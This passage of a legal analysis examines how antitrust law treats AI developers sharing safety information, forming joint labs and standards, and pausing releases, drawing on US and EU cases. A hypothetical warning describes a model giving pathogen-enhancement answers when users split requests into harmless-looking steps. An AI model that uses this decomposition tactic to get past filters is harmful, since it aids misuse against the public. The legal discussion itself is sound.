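Developers can break section 1 of the Sherman Act by sharing too much information with one another, even if they never agree to slow down. Suppose A and B make no promises about launch dates, but their safety teams talk every week. A plaintiff could use those conversations as evidence of a secret agreement on prices or output, which a court might condemn under the per se rule. The plaintiff could also challenge the exchange itself, without claiming that A and B agreed on any price or delay, and the court would then apply the rule of reason. The federal appeals court that covers California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, recognised both kinds of claim in 1990, according to a US government note for the OECD's *Roundtable on Information Exchanges Between Competitors Under Competition Law* (2010).

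### Three cases on prices and pay

Competitors can create an agreement to exchange information without much formality, as the Supreme Court's *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969) shows. Eighteen makers of cardboard boxes, which together accounted for about 90% of shipments from plants in the south-eastern United States, asked each other what they had last charged or quoted particular customers. A company that answered expected the others to answer its own requests. No company promised to charge a particular price, the requests were irregular, and any company could stop answering at any time. The Court still held that this expectation was enough for an agreement under section 1 of the Sherman Act.

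The Court then found that the exchange had weakened price competition, because a company that knew a rival's price usually matched it. It reached this conclusion even though prices were falling and the number of manufacturers in the region had grown from 30 to 51 in eight years. Justice Fortas, who agreed with the result, pointed to evidence that prices had sometimes dropped sharply when companies stopped exchanging them. Three justices dissented, partly because anyone with $50,000 to $75,000 could start making boxes, which made coordination less likely to last. Frontier developers could not make that argument, since a new competitor would need billions of dollars.

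Makers of gypsum wallboard similarly telephoned one another to confirm the prices they were charging specific customers, according to Quimbee's summary of *United States v. United States Gypsum Co*. They said they needed the information to comply with another federal law, which limited charging customers different prices unless the seller was meeting a rival's offer. The Supreme Court rejected that excuse in 1978, so A and B could not expect a good purpose to excuse an exchange of current prices. But the Court also wrote that exchanges of information between competitors do not always harm competition and can increase it. It told judges to look mainly at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. Because the case was criminal, prosecutors also had to prove intent, but a private plaintiff need not prove it if the exchange harmed competition.

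Judge Sotomayor (2001) applied this guidance to pay in *Todd v. Exxon Corp*. Roberta Todd, an Exxon employee, accused fourteen oil and petrochemical companies, which together employed 80–90% of the industry's workforce, of sharing detailed salary figures and using them to hold salaries down. The trial court dismissed the suit, but the appeals court reinstated it. Sotomayor took Todd's allegations as true, as judges must at that stage, and decided only that Todd could pursue the claim.

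The trial judge had thought the jobs too varied for the companies to coordinate on pay. Sotomayor answered that the companies had allegedly overcome this by comparing their jobs with benchmark jobs at Chevron and agreeing on percentage adjustments for the differences. Exxon could match 70–80% of its jobs this way. AI developers that run the same evaluations and exchange scores are creating a similar basis for comparison, even though they might argue that their models are too different for anyone to coordinate on.

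The oil companies had also used an outside consultant, Towers Perrin, to compile the figures. This did not protect them, because a company could request results covering as few as three competitors, and staff from the companies met at least three times a year to discuss current and future salary budgets.

### Why safety warnings look risky, and what makes most of them lawful

Courts worry more about an exchange of information when a few companies dominate the market, as they do in frontier AI. They also worry more when the exchange includes current or future figures that identify a particular company, because a rival can use them to match that company or to catch it breaking a secret agreement. In 1921 the Supreme Court condemned hardwood producers who reported "the minutest details of their business" to each other. Four years later it approved a flooring association's reports of average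 past prices, which buyers could also read. Courts look more favourably on published figures because customers can use them to shop around.

Most of these points count against sharing a safety warning. A's rivals need the warning quickly and in detail, and they need it before people who might misuse it. A could lower its antitrust risk by waiting three months, averaging its result with those of its rivals and publishing everything, but its rivals would then get the warning late and without the details, and criminals could read it too.

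A's best defence is that its warning is technical. The three leading cases all concerned prices or pay, and knowing that a certain prompt gets past a filter does not help B predict what A will charge. The Justice Department and the FTC drew this distinction in 2014, when they said that sharing technical information about hacking "is not likely to raise antitrust concerns" (quoted by the International Center for Law & Economics, or ICLE, a free-market research group). However, the US note to the OECD lists new product development as a sensitive subject, alongside prices and output. It may be the most sensitive one for AI developers, because they publish their subscription prices but usually keep unreleased capabilities and launch dates secret.

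A and B could also cite a 1925 case in which cement manufacturers had shared details of specific customers' orders. They did this to catch contractors who claimed more cement than a job needed in order to get a lower price. The Supreme Court allowed the exchange because the manufacturers were protecting themselves against fraud. AI developers have a similar problem when a criminal spreads a project across several companies' models, so that no company sees the whole of it. The case supports sharing information about the person misusing the models much more strongly than sharing information about the developers' own future products.

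Sharing technical information is not always legally safe, though. The settlement of the 1969 case about pollution controls restricted the carmakers' exchange of confidential technical information about the equipment. The government feared that a company would have little reason to develop better technology if it had to hand each advance to its rivals. A and B would face the same objection if they promised to share every safety improvement before using it. A's warning about a particular danger is much easier to defend, because A can still compete to build the best protection against it.

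The reason for exchanging information may also matter more than it once did. The Sling, a publication on competition policy, reports that the Justice Department, in a filing in a case against pork producers, urged the court to consider an exchange's justification and market context rather than market shares. This approach would favour a real safety exchange over one merely labelled "safety". It would also let plaintiffs challenge an exchange between developers with modest market shares.

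### The safety zone of 1996

Until 2023, companies could check some exchanges against a short list of conditions. The Justice Department and the FTC had published it in 1996 as part of a set of policy statements on health care. Except in extraordinary circumstances, they would not challenge hospitals, doctors and other providers for taking part in surveys of prices or pay if:

- a third party managed the survey;
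- the data were more than three months old; and
- at least five providers contributed to each statistic, none of them supplied more than 25% of it by weight, and nobody could work out an individual provider's figures.

The minimum of five contributors makes it harder to work out any one contributor's figure from an average. If only A and B contribute, A's figure is 40 and the average is 50, then A knows that B's figure is 60. With five contributors, A can calculate only the total for the other four.

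Companies in many other industries designed their information exchanges around these conditions, according to *DOJ Antitrust Division Withdraws Three Health Care Policy Statements* (2023), a client note from the law firm Paul, Weiss. The Justice Department withdrew the statements on February 3, 2023, calling them "overly permissive on certain subjects, such as information sharing" (quoted in the American Action Forum's *Justice Department Withdraws Health Care Antitrust Enforcement Policy Statements*). The FTC did the same in July. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, sees no legal or economic development that justified the withdrawal. Its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission Regarding Guidance* asks the agencies to restore the conditions as a minimum and then add wider protection for data that are old, anonymous or aggregated.

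The withdrawal made little difference to AI safety, because an exchange among frontier developers about their current models would not have qualified. The four defendants in *Buist* are one fewer than the minimum of five. Five or six developers could meet the minimum, but the three-month wait could leave a dangerous flaw unfixed through an entire product launch. Averaged results would not be useful either. If A's rivals learned only that one model in five had given usable instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, they would not know which prompts to block.

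An exchange outside the safety zone could still be legal, but the companies had to defend it under the rule of reason, as A and B would today. The withdrawal probably affected AI developers more by making their lawyers nervous than by changing the law, since Paul, Weiss took it as a sign that the Justice Department would pursue information exchanges more aggressively.

A replacement could fit safety warnings just as badly. ICLE proposes to protect data-sharing if an independent body runs it, the data are aggregated or anonymous and exclude current prices and future plans, and market participants can join on equal terms. The ban on prices and plans would suit A and B well. But it would be reckless to give equal access to a working method of extracting pathogen instructions, because a malicious group could set up a small AI company and ask to join. ICLE also wants separate protection for technical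 information about cyber threats. That might cover prompts that help someone break into a computer, but it's not clear that it would cover prompts about pathogens.

### Reporting a failed evaluation

Suppose A runs a dangerous-capability evaluation on a model it has not released, and the model fails. A's head of safety wants to warn B and three other developers, and drafts this message:

> Our next model, due in March, gave usable answers to 62 of 100 questions about making a pathogen more dangerous. It does this when a user splits the request into steps that each look harmless. We trained the model with five times the compute of our last one, and the problem appeared only near the end of training. A second filter that reads the whole conversation cuts the number of usable answers from 62 to 4 but adds 8% to the cost of each answer.

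Every sentence has some safety value, but a lawyer would cut about half of the message.

| Item in the draft | How it helps rivals with safety | What it reveals about A's business | What A could send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test method | They can run the same test | Very little | The full method, to named safety staff |
| Vulnerability | They can look for the same flaw | Very little | A full description, to the same people |
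| Mitigation | They can copy the filter or improve on it | Some technical know-how | The design of the filter |
| Capability level (62 of 100) | They can judge how serious the danger is | How strong A's next model is | A statement that the result was serious enough to need a fix |
| Release date | Hardly at all | When they will face a new competing product | Nothing |
| Training compute | They can judge whether their own models are large enough to have the problem | The scale and likely cost of A's programme | A comparison with models already on the market |
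| Cost of the filter | They can plan for the expense | A's costs, which affect its prices | Nothing, since rivals can measure their own |

Compute is the hardest item. B may be halfway through training a model and need to know when to start testing for the problem. A could say that the largest models on sale in January do not have it and that developers should test anything stronger. B could act on that without learning how much compute A used. B would still learn that A has a model stronger than those on sale, but it probably assumed that already.

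Even the shortened warning suggests that one of A's models failed a test. If A usually releases a model every spring, B may guess which model failed and take more time over its own. A can reduce this risk by recommending the test to everyone without saying which model prompted the recommendation. The other developers would then have to accept partly on trust that the danger is real, and a busy safety team might give the test low priority.

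A also has to be careful about what B sends back. After the cardboard-box case, a shared expectation that B will provide information in return is enough to make the exchange an agreement. This should do little harm if B responds with another technical warning. A can ask whether the filter worked on B's model, but it should not ask whether B still plans to launch in March.

Felstead thinks most safety collaboration short of a pause would probably survive the rule of reason. The shortened message should survive it, because a plaintiff would struggle to explain how the message made any model worse, later or more expensive. The original message is harder to defend, because four rivals would learn from it that A's next model is powerful, costly to run and due in March, and one of them might decide it could safely wait until May to release its own.

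### Safeguards and what they cost

The cheapest protection is to have a lawyer list the permitted topics before a call, listen in, stop anyone who mentions a launch date and keep a record. That would have stopped A and B's conversation drifting from dangerous prompts to a June launch. But finding a time for lawyers from both companies can take days, and engineers are less likely to think aloud in front of them. A and B could save time by approving a standard form in advance, with spaces for the test, the flaw and the fix but none for dates or costs. Safety staff could then send urgent warnings within hours and let the lawyers read them afterwards.

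Aggregated data is better for showing trends than for warning developers about problems. A yearly count of how many models failed each kind of test could help developers decide where to assign researchers without revealing whose models failed. But the count would arrive months late, and engineers could not use it to fix anything.

Developers can also send their reports through a neutral intermediary, such as an industry body. Developer A gives the intermediary the whole draft, including the score and the compute, and the intermediary removes A's name and the commercial details before passing on the rest. The intermediary can also notice patterns that no single developer could see. For example, if several developers report the same problem above a certain amount of compute, it can announce an approximate threshold without revealing whose models were involved.

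However, the intermediary adds a step to every exchange, and B cannot put follow-up questions directly to A's engineers. The intermediary also needs staff who can tell a dangerous answer from a wrong one, and its collection of reports would attract thieves. Reports are hard to keep anonymous in a group of five, because B can rule out its own and may recognise A's methods in another. The developers would also lose most of the legal protection if they met afterwards and discussed what the intermediary had removed, which was part of the problem in Sotomayor's case.

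A's warning could go only to what lawyers call a clean team, a group at B that takes no part in pricing, product plans or launch decisions. Companies often use such teams when negotiating a merger. They suit AI developers less well, because the person who most needs the warning, the head of safety, may also help decide whether a model is ready for release. B could let the team report that B's model fails a test without saying where the test came from. That protects A's information, but B's executives may hesitate to postpone a launch over a test they have only just heard of. Few people understand both AI and dangerous biology, so a smaller developer might not have enough of them to keep some away from product work.

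Purpose limits add almost no delay once the companies have signed them. A and B promise to use what they receive only to find and fix the danger, and to delete it by an agreed date. In *Todd*, by contrast, the oil companies allegedly assured each other that they would use the shared figures to set salaries. The limits make the information less useful. A finding that helps B block a prompt could also help it train a more reliable model, but B would need A's permission to use it that way. The limits are also hard to enforce, because B's engineers cannot forget what they have read.

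These safeguards work best on written reports, from which someone can delete the sensitive lines. They work less well when B's staff test A's unreleased model, because the testers see what it can do. Felstead notes that such access could let a competitor infer market-sensitive information. A could run the tests on its own computers and allow only questions about biology, so B's testers would learn little about how well the model writes software. But the testers might then miss a danger that appears only when the model writes and runs code.

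## Joint research ventures, common standards and pooled AI projects

A and B could set up a joint safety laboratory instead of exchanging warnings and lending each other testers. They would sign a contract, contribute staff, computers and access to both unreleased models, and share whatever the laboratory finds. US courts are more lenient with a venture like this than with a bare promise between competitors, because the partners combine their resources to make something. If their biologists and engineers build a better filter together, both companies can sell a better product, which antitrust law counts as a benefit to competition. A bare promise to wait until June would instead keep products off the market.

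Two retailers near Chicago benefited from this leniency in 1985. Polk Brothers, which sold appliances, and Forest City, which sold building materials, built adjoining stores and each promised not to sell the other's main goods. Courts would condemn that promise under the per se rule if it stood alone, because it would divide a market. But a federal appeals court applied the rule of reason, because Polk would not have joined the project if its new neighbour could sell appliances to the customers Polk attracted. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote, in a passage Felstead quotes, that the rule of reason is the norm when cooperation "contributes to productivity through integration of efforts".

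### The ancillary-restraints test in a joint laboratory

The retailers' promise was an ancillary restraint, like Aya's promise not to poach nurses. The Justice Department and the FTC summarised the test for such restraints in guidelines that they issued in 2000 and withdrew in December 2024. The withdrawal did not change the test itself, which comes from the courts. A judge would ask three questions about each restriction in the laboratory's contract:

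1. Have A and B really combined resources? Shared staff, computing power and model access would count. A "laboratory" that consisted of a monthly meeting and a joint launch calendar would not.
2. Does the restriction relate to the laboratory's work? A limit on what A's testers may do with B's model does. A minimum price for chatbot subscriptions does not, even if the extra income pays for the laboratory.
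3. Does the laboratory reasonably need the restriction? A and B don't have to prove that the project would collapse without it, but they will probably lose if a much milder restriction would work as well.

A restriction that passes avoids the per se rule, but it can still be illegal. A plaintiff can argue that it does more harm than good to competition.

Courts also give a venture some freedom over its own products. Texaco and Shell combined their refining and petrol sales in the western United States, and the venture charged the same price for both brands. In *Texaco v. Dagher* (2006), the Supreme Court held that this was not per se illegal, because the venture was pricing its own petrol. By the same reasoning, if A and B jointly built a model for testing other models, their venture could decide when to release it, but would not have the same freedom over the models that A and B sell separately.

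### How the NCRPA works

Congress wrote some of this leniency into the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (NCRPA), which began in 1984 as a law on joint research. According to Felstead, its supporters argued that fear of litigation was holding back American technology. Congress extended the law to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004.

The Act defines a joint venture broadly enough that A and B's laboratory would easily qualify. The definition covers scientific study, the testing of engineering techniques, work on prototypes and the exchange of research information. It also covers the "experimental production and testing of models", although in 1984 Congress presumably meant physical models.

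According to the Department of Justice's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA*, a qualifying venture gets two benefits even if it doesn't file a notification. Courts must judge it under the rule of reason, and the rules on legal fees are more favorable to defendants. In an ordinary antitrust case, only a winning plaintiff recovers its lawyers' fees. Under the Act, a winning defendant can recover them too if the claim was frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or in bad faith. This helps against speculative lawsuits, but A and B would still have to pay their own lawyers after defeating a serious one.

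To limit the damages they might owe, A and B also have to notify the government:

1. They sign a written agreement to form the venture.
2. Within 90 days, one of them sends the Justice Department and the FTC the members' names and a description of the venture's nature and objectives. It encloses a draft public notice, for which the Justice Department prescribes even the margins.
3. Within 30 days of receiving this, the government publishes a notice in the Federal Register, its official journal. The notice names the members and describes the work in general terms, while the rest of the filing stays confidential.
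4. The limit on damages takes effect on publication, or after 30 days if the government misses its deadline.
5. The venture files again within 90 days whenever a member joins or leaves.

Anyone who sues after that can recover only the actual loss, plus interest and legal fees. If a jury found that the laboratory had cost customers $50 million, A and B would owe about that much instead of $150 million. The limit also applies to suits by state attorneys general and to claims under state antitrust laws, which an assurance from the Justice Department could not affect. But publishing a venture's notice does not mean the government approves the venture, and the government can still sue to stop the work.

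The Act does not cover market division, exchanges of price and cost information that the venture doesn't reasonably need, or restrictions on what members produce or sell outside the venture. Felstead concludes that the Act may not protect development pauses either, and suggests amending it to cover pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review.

The wording excludes even A and B's narrow promise to hold back the affected models for eight weeks. Several of the exclusions make an exception for whatever the venture reasonably requires, but the exclusions covering members' own production and sales do not. Even if a court accepted the promise as ancillary to the laboratory, A and B could therefore owe treble damages if they lost under the rule of reason.

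| Term in the laboratory's contract | Ancillary-restraints test | NCRPA |
|---|---|---|
| A uses B's model only for the laboratory's research | Should pass | Covered |
| Neither recruits the other's laboratory staff during the project | Should pass if it applies only to those staff | Covered if the laboratory reasonably needs it |
| Neither releases an affected model for eight weeks | Might well pass | Not covered |
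| Neither does its own research on the same danger | Hard to justify | Not covered, unless needed to protect shared secrets |
| Neither adopts stronger safeguards than the laboratory recommends | Should fail | Not covered |

The contract would also have to settle who owns the laboratory's inventions, which the Act allows the venture to patent and license.

### Informal contact between researchers

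The Act suits a laboratory with its own budget and building much better than an informal exchange between two researchers, because it guarantees the rule of reason only to people who are making or performing a contract. There is usually no contract when A's head of safety calls B about a dangerous prompt.

A and B can sign a contract and start work the same day, because the 90 days are only a deadline for filing. Agreeing on the contract takes longer, since lawyers have to decide what the venture will study and who may see the results, and the flaw could be public by the time they finish.

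A and B could sign a standing agreement in advance to find and fix dangerous capabilities, and notify the government of it. Later calls about dangerous prompts would count as carrying out that agreement. But the limit on damages covers only conduct within the scope of the notification, so it would not protect a call that turned to launch dates. A university or small company that could help with one urgent problem would first have to join the agreement, which would require another filing.

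The public notice may discourage companies too. Subscribers sued four developers six days after an essay and some replies on social media, so a developer's lawyers may not want to publish a list of the rivals it works with. Companies that simply exchange warnings would also gain little, because a court would normally apply the rule of reason anyway.

### AI organisations that have used the Act

The closest example of an AI safety venture under the NCRPA is MLCommons, a non-profit association that develops tests for AI systems. Its 46 original members included Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Baidu, according to the Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2020). MLCommons notified the government on September 15, 2020, and the notice appeared two weeks later. The notice described the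 planned work as research on measuring and validating machine learning and did not mention safety.

MLCommons has since moved into safety. Its paper *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* describes a family of benchmarks that test 12 categories of hazard with 59,624 prompts. People from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have collaborated in the working group behind them. However, the 2020 notice does not list OpenAI or Anthropic as members. A company that lends staff without joining a notified venture may have trouble claiming the limit on damages.

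MLCommons has kept growing despite the large amount of paperwork. The Department of Justice's notice of March 2025 listed five new members and three departures, less than three months after the previous filing. Amazon was among the many additions in the notice of January 2026. An association like MLCommons can handle these filings with a few administrative staff, and it has little to hide because it publishes its results. A and B would be working on unreleased models, so they would have more reason to worry about what a notice revealed.

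The Frontier Model Forum does not appear to have filed a notification, although the Act can cover the research, standards and information sharing it supports. Developers can also work through a consortium run by NIST, the US government's standards agency. Consortium members sign a cooperative research agreement. NIST tells applicants to leave proprietary information out of their letters of interest because it will not treat that information as confidential.

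### Common safety standards

A common test of how models respond to dangerous prompts would let buyers compare models and save each developer from having to invent its own test. AI companies already share some standards. OpenAI (2025) announced in December that it was founding the Agentic AI Foundation with Anthropic and Block, and contributed a simple format for giving AI agents instructions about a project. A format like this carries little antitrust risk because it doesn't keep anyone's model off the market, as a safety standard might.

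Since 2004 the NCRPA has protected organisations that develop voluntary standards. Courts judge their standards work under the rule of reason, the Act's fee rules apply, and organisations that notify the government also get the limit on damages. To qualify, an organisation must be open, balance the interests of those affected, follow fair procedures, hear appeals and work by consensus. The standards body that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google discussed in 2026 would not qualify if the three companies wrote the rules alone.

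The protection also covers only the organisation, not the companies that take part. Suppose companies A and B send engineers to a qualifying body and use their votes to shut out a rival. The body would owe only the rival's actual loss, but A and B could still owe three times that amount.

Felstead asks whether the mutual auditor in Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme could count as a standards body. The idea has some promise, since the exclusions for standards bodies cover prices, market division and commercial information but do not mention output. An open and balanced auditor might therefore be able to publish a danger threshold above which no model should go on sale. But the Act covers only voluntary standards, and it would not protect developers who promised one another that they would obey the threshold.

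In the worst abuses of safety standards, established companies have used them to keep out a new technology. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the new technology was plastic tubing for electrical wires. A private fire-safety association, whose model electrical code most American states and cities adopted, was due to vote on approving it. Makers of steel tubing recruited 230 people to join the association and vote as they were told, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. There was a real safety question to debate, because burning plastic gives off toxic fumes, but the recruits were there only to vote as instructed. The steel companies had broken none of the association's rules. A jury still found Allied Tube, one of those companies, liable, and the Supreme Court rejected its defence that it was only trying to influence legislation.

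In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a gas heater maker complained that an industry association had twice denied its heater a seal of approval, using tests that were not objective. Some of the maker's competitors helped run the tests, and gas companies would not supply gas for a heater without the seal. The Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed. The refusal to supply gas did more damage than the lack of a seal, because customers could not use the heater without gas.

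AI developers could do something similar without intending to. Suppose A, B and three other companies agree that a safe model must have a filter on its developer's own servers. Users can run an open-weight model without such a filter, so no open-weight developer could meet the standard. The companies may have a good reason for the rule, because people do remove safeguards from downloaded models. But it also excludes their cheapest competitors, which could lose their customers if cloud providers refused to host models that failed.

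A court would probably take a more favorable view of a standard that set a result, such as blocking 95% of a set of dangerous requests, and let each developer choose how to reach it. An open-weight developer might meet it by removing the dangerous knowledge during training. Publishing the evidence for the standard and allowing appeals to people outside the five companies would also help. But these procedures are slow, and a standards body that takes two years to reach consensus may produce a test for models that are no longer used.

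### Shared training runs and mergers

A and B could go further and train their next model together, or merge their whole frontier programmes. A shared run would save money and remove the race between them for that model. It could also be subject to merger law, which requires companies to notify the government of large deals and wait before completing them. A contract to share one training run might avoid section 7 of the Clayton Act if neither company acquired shares or assets, but section 1 of the Sherman Act would still apply.

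If A and B merged fully, they could delay all their models for safety without violating Section 1, which does not apply to decisions within a single company. But the government might block the merger because it would end competition between them.

Regulators start by defining a market. They commonly ask whether a single company that controlled all the products in it could profitably raise the price by about 5%. If too many customers would switch to cheaper open-weight models, those models belong in the market too. Regulators then measure how concentrated the market is by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. With five developers at 20% each, the total is 5 × 20² = 2,000. If two of them merge, the total rises by 800 to 40² + 3 × 20² = 2,800. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, regulators presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the total by more than 100 to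 a level above 1,800, so this merger would exceed both limits.

Market shares are less useful for judging joint research, because the most important models do not exist yet. The withdrawn guidelines of 2000 instead presumed a joint research venture lawful if at least three independent research programmes outside it had the resources and incentive to do closely competing work. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* suggest bringing back a similar presumption for ventures that do not result in a monopoly or duopoly.

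Felstead doubts that the old conditions would help frontier developers. They might have helped a small venture. If A, B and three other companies were the only frontier developers, a venture between A and B would leave the three outside efforts that the conditions required, but if a third developer joined, only two would remain. A venture to prevent dangerous models works best if every frontier developer takes part, so the presumption would have disappeared as the venture became more useful. Chinese developers could bring the number back up to three if regulators counted them. The NCRPA already requires courts to consider worldwide capacity where appropriate.

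Regulators have a good reason to want several research efforts. Suppose developers A and B try different ways of blocking pathogen instructions, and each has an independent 50% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. If they merge, drop one method and raise the other's chance to 60%, the chance that they end up with no working method rises from 25% to 40%.

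For most products that would decide the question, since customers can buy whichever version works. But a dangerous AI model can harm the public even if another developer's model is safe, so both need to be safe. The chance of that is 25% if A and B work separately and share nothing, and 60% if they merge, even though the merged programme drops one method. If A and B instead pursue both methods and share whatever succeeds, the chance that both models are safe rises to 75%. They could do that through a joint laboratory, without merging.

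### The case against American carmakers

Competition authorities have twice accused carmakers of using joint work on a safety technology to delay it. The Justice Department brought the American case in 1969, although the government had encouraged the companies to cooperate. Car exhaust caused about 60% of the country's air pollution, according to Time's *Cooperation or Conspiracy*, and officials hoped that carmakers would clean it up faster by working together. The Department alleged that the companies had instead used their cooperation to delay pollution-control equipment since 1953.

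In 1955 the carmakers had agreed to share their patents on pollution controls. The Department claimed that they also coordinated when to install the equipment. In 1961, for example, they allegedly agreed to wait until the 1963 models to install a device that captured engine fumes on cars sold outside California, although they could have done so a year earlier. Without such an agreement, a company that had the device ready could have advertised cleaner cars and embarrassed its competitors.

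A grand jury investigated the carmakers for 18 months without charging anyone, according to the federal district court in Los Angeles in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (affirmed in 1970). The civil case then settled after eight months of negotiation. Several states, counties and cities objected because they wanted to claim treble damages and needed either a judgment or an admission of fault. The court refused to let them join the case, but it preserved the grand jury evidence so that they could ask for it later. *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* records that plaintiffs in the later private lawsuits conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay.

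The settlement restricted the carmakers' exchange of confidential technology and also barred them from presenting a joint position to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association* (1982). By 1981 the Justice Department wanted to relax the settlement. The court agreed that August but withdrew its approval in November because the Department had not explained the change or invited public comment, as the law required. A year later the court approved the *Modified Final Judgment* (1982).

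The new judgment was clearer. It allowed the carmakers to do joint research on pollution controls if the research was otherwise lawful, but barred them from agreeing to delay the equipment or limit one another's choice of installation dates. They could also make joint statements to regulators, as long as no company agreed to withhold its own views. AI developers could reasonably follow the same rule. Under it, two developers could jointly tell Congress that a safeguard needs another year, but they could not agree that one of them would stay silent if it could have the safeguard ready sooner.

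The judgment required the carmakers to send the Department copies of some agreements, including those to share future patents and those to restrict publicity about research. Such terms can be harmless, but they can also stop a company from gaining anything by being first.

### The European decision on diesel cars

On July 8, 2021, the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, a total of €875,189,000, for limiting competition in cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler also took part but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel, according to IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition* (2021).

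The companies' engineers had met regularly to discuss a system that sprays a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust, where it turns harmful nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. A car that uses more AdBlue can clean its exhaust better, but it needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014 the companies coordinated tank sizes and the distance a car could travel between refills. They also exchanged estimates of how much AdBlue an average car would use. Each could then be confident that its rivals would not sell a much cleaner car. The Commission, as quoted by DieselNet, said they had "removed the uncertainty about their future market conduct".

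According to DieselNet, this was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on a restriction of technical development. The Commission did not accuse the companies of fixing prices or dividing customers. It reduced the fines by 20%, a discount that Kramer Levin's *Car emissions case* also records, because the companies had no earlier case to guide them. BMW replied in *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* (2021) that the Commission had dropped most of its original charges and that the talks had not influenced BMW's products, although the company had acknowledged its part in order to settle. Under EU law, the Commission does not have to prove that any car became dirtier to punish an agreement that by its nature restricts competition.

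The carmakers had also worked together in ways that the Commission's competition department chose not to pursue. It listed eight of these, with reasons, in a letter to the companies, *Case AT.40178* (2021). Most have a close counterpart in AI safety:

| What the carmakers did together | Why officials left it alone | Possible counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developed software for dosing AdBlue | Each company set it up for its own cars | A shared testing platform that each developer adapts to its own models |
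| Concentrated joint research on liquid-based systems | Each could still develop and sell other technologies | A joint filter project whose members may pursue other methods |
| Standardised the opening for refilling the tank | It made refilling cheaper and did not affect cleaning | A common format for incident reports |
| Wrote minimum quality requirements for parts | Each could demand more | A minimum set of tests before release |
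| Planned a network for supplying AdBlue | They shared data on demand only in anonymous, combined form | Plans for secure testing centres, based on combined forecasts |
| Prepared a common position on future laws | They were only trying to influence legislation | Joint proposals to lawmakers |

The letter gives officials' views rather than a formal decision, and American courts do not have to follow it. But its reasoning resembles that of the 1982 American judgment and the NCRPA, which does not cover most limits on members' other research. Under all three, cooperation is much easier to defend if each company remains free to do more than its partners, or to do it sooner.

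Developers can lose that freedom through an agreement that sounds sensible. Strict filters annoy customers because they also block harmless questions. If A and B agreed that no filter should refuse more than 2% of harmless biology questions, the limit would resemble the carmakers' limit on tanks. Neither could win over cautious hospitals by offering a stricter model. A minimum standard is safer, because A can block more dangerous requests than it requires. It becomes a problem if A and B privately agree that neither will exceed it.

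Complying with government rules would not protect A and B from that charge. The Commission objected to the carmakers' agreement because it discouraged them from cleaning exhaust better than EU emissions law required. A and B might be tempted to agree not to use the filter that reads whole conversations, because it makes every answer more expensive. Each could make that decision on its own, but if they agreed on it, they would be doing what the carmakers did, even if both models had passed every test the law required.

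## Competition law in the European Union, the United Kingdom and China

A and B sell their models in Europe as well as the United States, so the European Commission could fine them for an agreement that Congress had exempted from US antitrust law. American wood pulp exporters faced this problem in the 1980s, when the Commission accused them and others of coordinating the prices they charged European customers. Some of the Americans belonged to an export association that a US statute exempted from antitrust law, and they argued that the Commission should respect the exemption. In 1988 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected their argument because the US statute allowed export cartels but did not require them, so the companies could have obeyed both laws.

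An American exemption that only allowed a pause would have the same weakness, but a law that ordered one would at least create a real conflict between American and foreign law. European approval likewise would not protect A and B in an American court. In 1993 the US Supreme Court let a case proceed against London reinsurers even though their conduct was lawful in Britain.

The European Commission can act against foreign companies whose agreements affect trade in the EU. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, expect this power to cover most agreements between large AI developers, because they sell worldwide and have European subsidiaries. The Commission can fine each company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, so a company with a turnover of $40 billion could be fined up to $4 billion, even if only a tenth of its sales are European. It can also order the companies to stop. National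 courts will not enforce the agreement, and customers can sue for damages.

### Article 101

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that may affect trade between member states and whose "object or effect" is to restrict competition. It also covers concerted practices, in which companies that have no agreement knowingly cooperate instead of competing.

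An agreement restricts competition by object if it is harmful by its nature. Examples include fixing prices, limiting output and paying a rival to delay a product. The Commission does not have to prove such an agreement's effect on the market, but for other agreements it has to show a likely harmful effect.

A pause would probably restrict competition by object. In 2008 the Court of Justice considered a plan by Irish beef processors to cut their industry's capacity by about a quarter. Those that stayed in the industry would pay the others to close their plants and leave. The processors said they were rescuing an industry in crisis, but the Court held that a legitimate aim did not change the plan's object. The Court sometimes lets professional and sporting bodies restrict competition for the public good, but it ruled in 2023 that this exception does not cover restrictions by object.

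A and B would therefore have to rely on Article 101(3), which exempts an agreement that meets four conditions:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction is indispensable to achieving it.
4. The companies do not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

Safety can count under the first condition. In 1994 the Commission exempted a joint venture in car glass partly because the new glass would make driving safer. But the companies have to prove with convincing evidence that they meet all four conditions. A and B could do that fairly easily for a jointly developed filter, by showing how many dangerous answers it blocks. For a pause, they would have to prove that racing makes models less safe, and Hua and Belfield note that competition law generally assumes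 that racing improves products. The statement that senior staff of rival companies signed in July 2026 would help, although regulators might discount it because the companies' own people wrote it.

### Information exchange after *T-Mobile Netherlands*

In June 2001 the five Dutch mobile operators met and discussed cutting the standard payments to dealers who signed up customers. The Court of Justice ruled in *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009) that a single meeting can be enough for a concerted practice. If a company stays in the market after hearing a rival's plans, courts presume that it took them into account unless it proves otherwise.

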